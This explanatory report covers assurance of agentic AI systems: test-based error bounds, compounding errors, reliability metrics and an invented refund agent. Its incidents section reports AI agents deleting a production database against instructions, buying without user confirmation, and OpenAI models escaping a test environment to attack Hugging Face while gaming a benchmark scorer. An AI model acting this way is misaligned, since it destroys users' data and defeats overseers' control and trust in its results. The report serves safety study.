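# Assurance of agentic AI systems: controllability, constraint, monitoring and accountability

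## What assurance is and what makes an AI system an agent

Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers developed it for systems such as railway signalling and autopilots, whose failures can kill people, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence. Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents. An agent is an AI model with software around it that lets it pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and deal with customers. An agent can move money or delete a file before anyone has read its output, so its assurance has to cover whether people can control, constrain and monitor it and hold someone to account for what it does, as well as whether its answers are correct.

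### Claims, evidence and argument

The vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the word for the process of justifying claims so that it is rational to believe them. The first definition treats assurance as something an organisation has and the second as work it does, but both tie it to a claim rather than to general trust in a product.

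Suppose an online shop trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label refund requests as valid or not valid. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, a claim puts limits on a clearly defined property, on the uncertainty about it, and on how long and under what conditions the claim applies. "The classifier is accurate" is too vague to meet this definition. The shop could instead claim, with 95% confidence, that until the classifier is next retrained, it mislabels fewer than 7% of requests about the shop's own orders.

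Evidence is data that bear on the claim, such as results from tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument explains why those data support the claim. For the shop, it would include reasons to think that the test requests resemble next month's and that the tested version is the one in use. A document that sets out the claims, evidence and argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claims concern safety.

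Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe what goes wrong when assurance lacks claims, evidence or a sound argument connecting them. Confidence has no basis if the claims lack evidence, and testing is unfocused if there are no claims to test. They worry most about claims and test results with no sound argument connecting them, because these look like assurance. They think agents undermine this argument in particular, by weakening assumptions that established test methods make.

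The claim being assured can also be the wrong one. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). A classifier that perfectly reproduces the shop's refund policy passes verification, but it fails validation if the policy cheats customers.

People often use "assurance" loosely for several neighbouring activities. Richard and colleagues keep them apart:

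- Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions: the shop runs 1,000 requests through the classifier and counts 30 wrong labels.
- Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria, for example whether 3% is low enough. AI developers often use the word for the test and the judgment together.
- The decision to deploy weighs that judgment alongside need, cost and schedule, and it usually belongs to someone outside the test team.

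Certification is a further step, in which an independent party attests that a system meets a set of requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE define the certifying authority separately from the authority that approves the system. A certificate can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but only for what its requirements cover. A shop with a long backlog may reasonably deploy a classifier with little assurance if mistakes have minor consequences, but a hospital should not.

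### How held-out accuracy assures a classifier

For classifiers, the argument has a standard form. Developers split the data in two, build the model on the training set and score it on the test set, a method Hardt (2025) calls machine learning's "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Because developers keep the test set out of training, the classifier cannot simply have memorised the answers. Its accuracy is the share of test cases it labels correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how such tests began as a tool for funding decisions and became the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models.

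The 3% error rate is a fact about 1,000 old requests, and the shop wants to know about new ones. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives the step between them. Score each test request 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the test requests come independently from the same distribution as future requests, the expected value of every score is the true error rate, L. The observed error rate, L̂, is then the average of n such scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far an average of this kind can stray from its expected value, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set:

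L < L̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin on the right is 3.9 percentage points. The shop can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 6.9%, which supports its claim. With 10,000 test requests, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. A large part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing how the classifier works inside.

But this inference holds only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the system handles in use. If the shop tests on requests about kitchen goods and then starts selling furniture, its bound does not cover the furniture requests.

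The classifier also has to stay fixed, and the shop must have chosen it without using the test set. If the shop scores twenty versions on the same 1,000 requests and keeps the best, a standard correction for that choice widens the margin from 3.9 to 5.5 points. If the shop later retrains that version, the bound doesn't apply to the retrained classifier.

The last condition is easy to overlook because classifiers naturally meet it. The formula scores one output at a time. A classifier gives each request one label, each request has only one correct label, and no label changes the next request.

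### What makes a system an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts a spectrum built on interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more complex its goals and surroundings, the better it adapts, and the less supervision it needs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, draw a hard line instead. For them a system is an agent if it runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and otherwise it is not. ("Planning" here means output that we would associate with planning if a person produced it. It implies nothing about a mind.)

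A strict definition of an agent suits assurance better than a scale of agency because it is based on parts of the system that someone can inspect. Degrees of agency still help in judging how much inspection a system needs.

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model. Its control loop passes the model's output to the right place and feeds the result back in. Its memory holds the record of the current task and sometimes notes from earlier ones. Its tools are outside functions, and a tool call is the agent's request to run one, such as one that issues a refund or deletes a file. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, a sub-agent, by calling it as a tool. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the tools and modules,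 while many developers treat the two words as synonyms.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government guide for companies, adds access controls, human approvals and logging to the list of components. This is sensible, because an operator who removes the approval step creates a different agent even if the model is the same.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses the same idea in symbols. It defines an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's parameters and Σₜ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The two together determine the agent's actions. Adding a tool or a memory entry changes Σ from one time to the next, and so changes the agent, even if θ stays the same.

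### The refund agent

Suppose the invented shop now replaces its classifier with an agent. The refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month and makes about eight tool calls in each, or about 80,000 a month. It can issue refunds, send email, and look up orders, including their delivery and refund records. A person must approve refunds above $200. These make up about 5% of cases, so staff see roughly 500 a month and the agent completes the other 9,500 without approval. The agent has no sub-agents, though a larger shop might add one to check for fraud.

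A customer writes to ask for a refund because an espresso machine arrived with a cracked water tank. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It looks up the customer's orders and finds two, a coffee grinder and a $240 espresso machine.
2. It opens the espresso machine order. The parcel arrived nine days ago, well inside the shop's 30-day limit.
3. It looks up the courier's record, which lists the parcel as undamaged.
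4. It looks up earlier refunds on the order and finds $30, which the shop paid because the delivery was late.
5. Since the courier's record conflicts with the complaint, it emails the customer to ask for a photograph. The customer sends one that shows the crack.
6. It requests a refund of $210, the price less the $30. The amount is above $200, so the scaffold holds the payment until a member of staff approves it.
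7. It looks up the order again and finds the $210 refund recorded.
8. It emails the customer to confirm.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning steps and actions on one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the task ends. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Step 7 in the refund case checks for this kind of error.

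The old classifier would have given this request a single label, "valid", and been right. The agent can also classify the request as valid and still get the case wrong. If it skips step 4, it refunds $240 and the shop loses $30. If it opens the grinder order at step 2, every later step relies on the wrong record. The agent also selects the records it reads, while the classifier uses the information the shop gives it. And a wrong label does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas the agent has already sent the refund.

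A test of the agent therefore needs several judgments per case. For a similar refund task, Anthropic outlines a test that checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, sent a confirmation and showed empathy. It also checks whether the system recorded the refund as processed and whether the conversation took no more than ten turns. Combining these results into a single accuracy figure requires deciding how to weigh them.

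### Model, agent and deployed system

Evidence about the refund agent can concern what Richard and colleagues call the model, the agent or the deployed system. The shop rents its model from an AI developer. The agent is that model plus the shop's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The deployed system also includes the staff who approve refunds, the order database, the payment provider and any other agents involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

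Results at one level do not automatically carry over to the next. The developer's safety tests cannot cover the $200 approval rule, which the shop wrote later. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the scaffold can greatly affect safety. In one study of 750 tasks in physical or simulated environments, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. In another, Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for safer scaffolds for groups of agents and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. Because they were looking for favourable designs, the figure indicates how far a scaffold can move the result, not how far it typically does. Scaffolds also have their own prompts, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one component.

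Tests of the agent alone also leave a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each work as required, and that engineers miss them by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The shop could easily have such a failure if its warehouse logged returned parcels two days late. The agent would read "not returned", apply the policy correctly and refuse a refund that the customer is owed, even though the model, the tools and the database all worked as designed.

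### Four properties to assure

Controllability is the degree to which an authorized controller can observe a system's state and change it in time, by steering, pausing, stopping or taking over the system. For example, a shift manager who notices an agent refunding the wrong order can prevent the refund only if the halt takes effect before the money is sent.

A constraint is a rule about which actions, or sequences of actions, the agent may take. The $200 approval rule limits a single action, while a ban on splitting one large refund into two small ones limits a sequence. A constraint is enforced if the payment software blocks violations, and instructed if it appears only in the agent's prompt.

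Monitoring means observing an agent's behaviour in operation to detect problems and trigger a response. The shop might count refunds per customer and pause the agent when a customer receives a fifth refund in a week.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. The agent cannot be that party. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, the head of customer service might have to explain the payment to the shop's directors, who can discipline the manager or withdraw the agent.

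## Why task accuracy does not settle how an agent will behave

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on 1,000 past cases, and the agent reaches the right result in 97% of them. A score like that told the shop a good deal about its old classifier. It tells the shop much less about the agent, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. A test score supports a claim about use only if the tested cases and the tested system match those in use.
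2. An agent's inputs, tools, memory and plans take shape partly while it runs, so testers can match them only in part.
3. An agent can do harm on the way to a correct result.
4. An error at one step can make later steps wrong.

The classifier's error bound also depended on a match, but with agents a mismatch is easy to miss. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 papers and standards, cites research in which a model's refusal of harmful requests in text did not reliably carry over to its tool calls. A safety score from conversations is therefore weak evidence of how safely an agent will use tools.

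The refund agent also shows why testers can't simply replay old cases. In the espresso machine case, the agent emailed the customer to ask for a photograph. If the staff who handled the original case never asked for one, the test data contain no photograph, and the tester has to invent the customer's reply. The agent's later steps then depend on the invented reply. The same problem arises when the agent looks up a record the tester didn't expect, or acts on a note it saved last week.

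Agents sometimes cause harm while reaching a correct result, though this is rare. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and science tasks. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. An audit of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that counted as successes. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The exact count is uncertain because the audit relied on AI judges, which disagreed more about whether an action was unsafe than about other questions.

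Errors carry forward because an agent builds on its own earlier work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that pick up a wrong ID or a mistaken assumption early and reuse it as if it were correct. The output can be internally consistent and still wrong. If the refund agent opens the coffee grinder order by mistake at step 2, the courier record, refund history and price it reads next will all agree with one another, so nothing will look wrong.

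If the four premises hold, the 97% describes only the final results of 1,000 cases in one set-up. It is weak evidence about a different set-up and no evidence about what the agent did along the way.

### Eight assumptions in established testing

Richard and colleagues, who work on military command and control (the direction of forces by a commander and staff), looked for where established testing methods depend on a match between test and use. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions each method makes about the system under test, keeping only those its description stated or directly implied. They also interviewed about a dozen experts in testing, procurement, AI evaluation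 and military policy.

Eight assumptions remained, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Two requests in the same class can lead to very different trajectories |
| Specifiable inputs | They can list the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to look up, and may treat retrieved text as an instruction |
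| Fixed connections | The tools and services in use are those in the test | The set of tools and sub-agents can grow after the test |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference changes the steps that follow |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory builds up and alters behaviour under the same version number |
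| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to the end of the run | The agent splits the goal into subgoals and reorders them as conditions change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's input is another agent's output, written at run time |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in before harm occurs | The system is opaque, changes over time and may act faster than people can follow |

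In one of their military scenarios, an agent proposes to reassign two units. Moving a maintenance unit between support areas is harmless, but moving the unit that screens the main force an hour before it goes into action leaves that force exposed. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes would file both moves under "unit reassignment" and test only one.

In another scenario, an agent keeps a shared picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the agent's inferences with observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour now depends on material that did not exist when it was tested. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test. The refund agent could have the same problem if it saved a note that a certain courier's damage records are unreliable. If the note is wrong, it could affect hundreds of later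 refunds.

An agent that reorders its priorities because it has new information looks the same from the outside as one that has misunderstood its orders. Richard and colleagues find no agreed criterion for telling the two apart.

Models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested two models, each of which produced unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when a malicious user attacked it on its own. An attacker who used both together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack, the figure does not estimate how often agents would produce unsafe outputs when cooperating on ordinary work.

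The review covers public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions to some of these problems, and formal documents tend to leave out the informal know-how of experienced testers. The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts. The most important limit is that Richard and colleagues ran no tests. They mainly inferred the strain on each assumption by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods. The eight assumptions are best read as a list of places where an assurance argument could fail, with no estimate of how often it does. Richard and colleagues also propose ten narrower claims that evidence might support, and they do not conclude that testing is futile.

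### How errors compound over many steps

The effect of errors over many steps is easier to quantify. The simplest model treats each step as a separate trial. If each of N steps is correct with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then

P(all N steps correct) = pᴺ

With p = 0.99, an eight-step case is free of errors 92% of the time and a fifty-step case 61% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chance of an error-free case falls below one half at 69 steps. For the shop, 92% means about 770 cases a month with at least one wrong tool call. To reduce that to 100 cases, each call would need to be right 99.87% of the time.

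The formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, which can be lower than the chance of success. If the agent needlessly looks up the same order twice, that may count as an error, but it does not harm the customer.

Errors at different steps are also often dependent. Suppose again that each of the eight calls is wrong in 1% of cases. Then 92% of cases are flawless if no case contains more than one error, and 99% are flawless if all the errors fall in the same 1% of cases. Over fifty steps with the same accuracy, the range is 50% to 99%. Clustered errors affect fewer customers, but each of those customers suffers several at once. A shop that knows only its accuracy per step can't tell where in this range it falls.

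In practice, errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues used labels for every step of the software engineering and computer use runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were therefore roughly 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step.

Some of this gap may come from hard tasks, which produce more errors at every step. Wang and colleagues raise this problem about most of the evidence on dependent errors, but they cite an experiment that largely avoids it. In that experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task, then inserted wrong outputs into the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell. Earlier errors therefore cause some of the later ones, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the 11-to-14-fold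 gap they explain.

Errors accumulate more slowly when an agent can correct them. If the refund agent repairs half of its errors before they affect anything, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.5% per step. Assuming errors are independent, the share of cases with no uncorrected errors then rises from 92% to 96% over eight steps, and from 61% to 78% over fifty.

Wang and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of being contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 64% survive. Halving the rate of new errors, with no recovery, would raise survival only to about 31%. The parameters are illustrative, but the results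 show why an agent's ability to catch its mistakes can matter more than a moderate gain in accuracy.

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake. The environment made a large difference. Software engineering agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Computer use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved the task only 19% of the time. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, reports a similar pattern, in which most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled with long chains of steps when no error message prompted them.

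Agents can also fail to correct an error when they have evidence against it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling. The sample contains only failures, so the study can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

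The refund agent gets feedback on some errors but not others. If a payment fails, the agent finds out at step 7, when it looks for the refund in the order record. If it opened the wrong order at the start, every lookup still succeeds and no error message appears.

Some attempts at recovery also cause further damage. If the payment provider issues a refund but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again refunds the customer twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. An agent also cannot unsend an email if it discovers its mistake afterwards, though it can apologise.

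### Three incidents and the properties they lacked

Three incidents in which agents caused harm in real use show what was missing besides accuracy, and help to show whether higher accuracy would have prevented the harm. These cases became known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often agents fail.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 incident involving an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform. The assistant deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. No constraint enforced those instructions, so an assistant that wrote better code could still have deleted the data.

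Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Controllability was missing because the user had no effective chance to stop the purchase. A test that checks only whether an order goes through would count this run as a success. The shop's approval rule is meant to prevent the same failure, but it covers only refunds above $200.

The third incident was much larger, with about 700 agents taking part. In July 2026 several OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's own investigation and a separate analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

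The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July and promised to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

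The most obvious gap was in monitoring, and that gap undermined control too, since nobody can stop an attack they don't know about. The limits on where the agents could act also failed. OpenAI has since said that it watches its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, has faster ways to detect and stop unsafe activity, and is strengthening the isolation of models under test. It also pointed out that these models ran without the safeguards on its public products, so the incident is evidence more about internal testing than about those products.

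Accountability worked better, but only partly. OpenAI published an account of its conduct and gave the outside researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. Its report also left out the prompt its staff had given the agents. METR and Redwood could judge what they saw but could not impose consequences.

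In this case, a high test score would have been a sign that the agents had misbehaved. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task in the benchmark. They spent most of their effort making the automated scorer accept those answers as legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Objections

A critic could reply that this only requires a better score, one that measures accuracy over whole trajectories. The shop could mark a test case as a failure if any step was unacceptable, even when the final refund was correct. The classifier's error bound would then apply as before, and 30 bad trajectories in 1,000 would again support a limit of 6.9%.

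Scoring tests this way is a good reply to the premise about harm along the way, and the shop should do it. But the bound still holds only if the cases are independent and the agent doesn't change, and a memory that carries notes from one case to the next could break both conditions. The shop must also decide which actions are unacceptable, so it has to write down its constraints first.

Someone then has to recognise the bad trajectories, which is hard. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer use runs. A much smaller model they trained for the task did better, so the difficulty may shrink. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a failure rate also counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. Even a perfect estimate of the rate would not stop an agent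 from sending a wrong refund.

Another objection is that an agent capable enough never to make a serious mistake would not need control, constraint or monitoring. More capable models do leave fewer errors uncorrected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5, an early model with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%. But the strongest model made so few errors that about 5% of its answers would remain wrong after correction, against about 25% for GPT-3.5.

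Still, the objection assumes that the agent never makes serious mistakes in use, which the shop cannot establish from its test score. Progress in newer models offers only limited reassurance. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many leading models broke constraints under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations did not reliably do better. In the Hugging Face case, greater skill at hacking made the harm possible. Even a faultless agent would need steering when the shop changes its refund policy.

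Others might doubt that any of this is new, because deployed classifiers had similar problems. The mix of customers changes, and a classifier can change the data it later receives. If the shop's old classifier approved complaints that contained the word "cracked", customers might learn to use the word. Richard and colleagues accept that test evidence about classifiers was already fragile for reasons like these. The premise that test conditions match conditions of use is therefore not specific to agents, and the shop can reuse much of what it learned about watching for changes in its data.

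But that kind of monitoring mostly tracks inputs and overall performance, and it could miss the effects of a change in the agent's memory, prompts or tools. The shop would have to monitor what the agent does as well as what customers send. The agent could also do more kinds of damage than a classifier. A classifier connected directly to the payment system could issue a wrong refund, but it couldn't open another customer's order or write an email nobody had planned.

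The last objection, that a well-controlled agent is useless if it fails at its task, is correct and limits the whole argument. An agent that refuses every refund will never overpay anyone, but it is no use to the shop. If the shop required approval for every case, its staff would review 10,000 cases a month instead of 500, and it might as well do without the agent. Koch and Wellbrock warn that overly aggressive controls can reduce task success without making a system much more trustworthy. They still consider task success necessary, but not sufficient.

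Systems with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite READY, a study of agents for businesses, which compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the refund agent's volume, that gap would mean 960 extra reviews a month, which the shop could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

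## Measuring reliability, and what testing cannot show

Agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so an organisation choosing between them needs to know how they fail as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues, who compared 15 models and found reliability lagging behind accuracy, built twelve metrics for this purpose. They surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four shared concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with disturbances (robustness), fails in ways people can anticipate (predictability) and does limited harm when it fails (safety).

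| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
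| | Environment | How much survives a change in data formats or tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | How much survives a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
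| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each of T tasks several times and record p̂ₜ, the share of runs of task t that succeed. The score is

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The squared term comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if all its runs pass or all fail, and 0 if half pass and half fail.

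Suppose the shop compares two refund agents. Agent A always solves the same 80% of cases and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each case every time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

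The last row is an example of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. For agent B it is 0.8⁵. Agent B looks better on pass@k, the chance of at least one success. That measure suits a programmer who can generate five drafts and keep one that works. The shop needs pass^k because the agent sends the money on its first attempt.

Agent A is manageable if the shop can find out what its failures have in common. If they all involve earlier partial refunds, like the one on the espresso machine, the shop can send those cases to staff. Agent B's failures follow no pattern, so staff would have to check everything. (A customer whom agent B wrongly refuses will at least probably succeed on a second try, while agent A will refuse the same customer every time.)

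High consistency alone does not show that a system performs well. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, solved only 20.5% of tasks on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page lists its outcome consistency as 0.76, because the model failed many tasks every time.

Measured scores also depend on the number of runs. With five runs per case, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because about a third of its cases would succeed in all five runs by luck. The researchers accept this, explaining in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public results page, that they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what further runs would show. Their original formula overstated the variation and scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the outcome-consistency scores in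 the first version of the paper are too low.

### Faults, confidence and harm

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without deliberate failures in the agent's tools:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

If the refund agent solves 97% of cases normally and 90% when its tools sometimes time out, its fault robustness is 0.93, the second rate divided by the first. The environment and prompt metrics have the same form. Because each metric is a ratio, a weak agent can score well. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has a perfect 1.00 for fault robustness on τ-bench.

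The Brier score needs the agent's stated confidence in each result, cᵢ, and the result itself, yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent that succeeds in 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence every time scores 0.84. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which cases to check. If it reported 95% for the cases it gets right and 30% for the others, it would score 0.98, and staff could review the low-confidence cases.

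Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is not entirely independent, because an agent that always reports 100% confidence has a score equal to its accuracy. This overlap would tend to make reliability appear to rise faster as models become more accurate, so it does not explain the slow improvement they found.

The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations could do:

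R_safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

The first bracket is the share of tasks with a violation. The second is the average severity of those violations, where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose the refund agent's safety score fell from 1.00 to 0.99 because it committed a severe violation in 1% of cases. An average of all four scores would fall by only 0.0025, but the shop would have 100 severe violations a month. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores on the other three measures cannot offset.

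The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. An agent with severe violations in 1% of cases and one with minor violations in 4% both score 0.99, so a shop should look at compliance and severity separately.

### What the 15 models showed

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask for refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings, and the agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

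The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero where possible. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they introduced tool faults and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

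Consistency improved little. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which matters for auditing. Consistency also varied greatly with the kind of task. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where the agent has far more freedom in how to proceed.

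Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but this may partly be because the test was easy. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool injects a fault into 20% of calls, then automatically retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the experiments worked this way, an error reached the agent in only about 2% of calls. Several models had more trouble with reworded requests, especially on GAIA. The researchers call it counterintuitive that an agent could handle a server error but do worse when a request is casually typed.

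Calibration improved noticeably, most clearly in Anthropic's models. Some of this could have come from accuracy alone, since an agent that always reports 95% confidence becomes better calibrated as it succeeds more often. Higher accuracy alone does not improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. A shop that sent the agent's low-confidence cases to staff would therefore gain little from most of these models' confidence scores.

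Safety improved most clearly, from 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.96 for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is the main way the refund agent can do harm.

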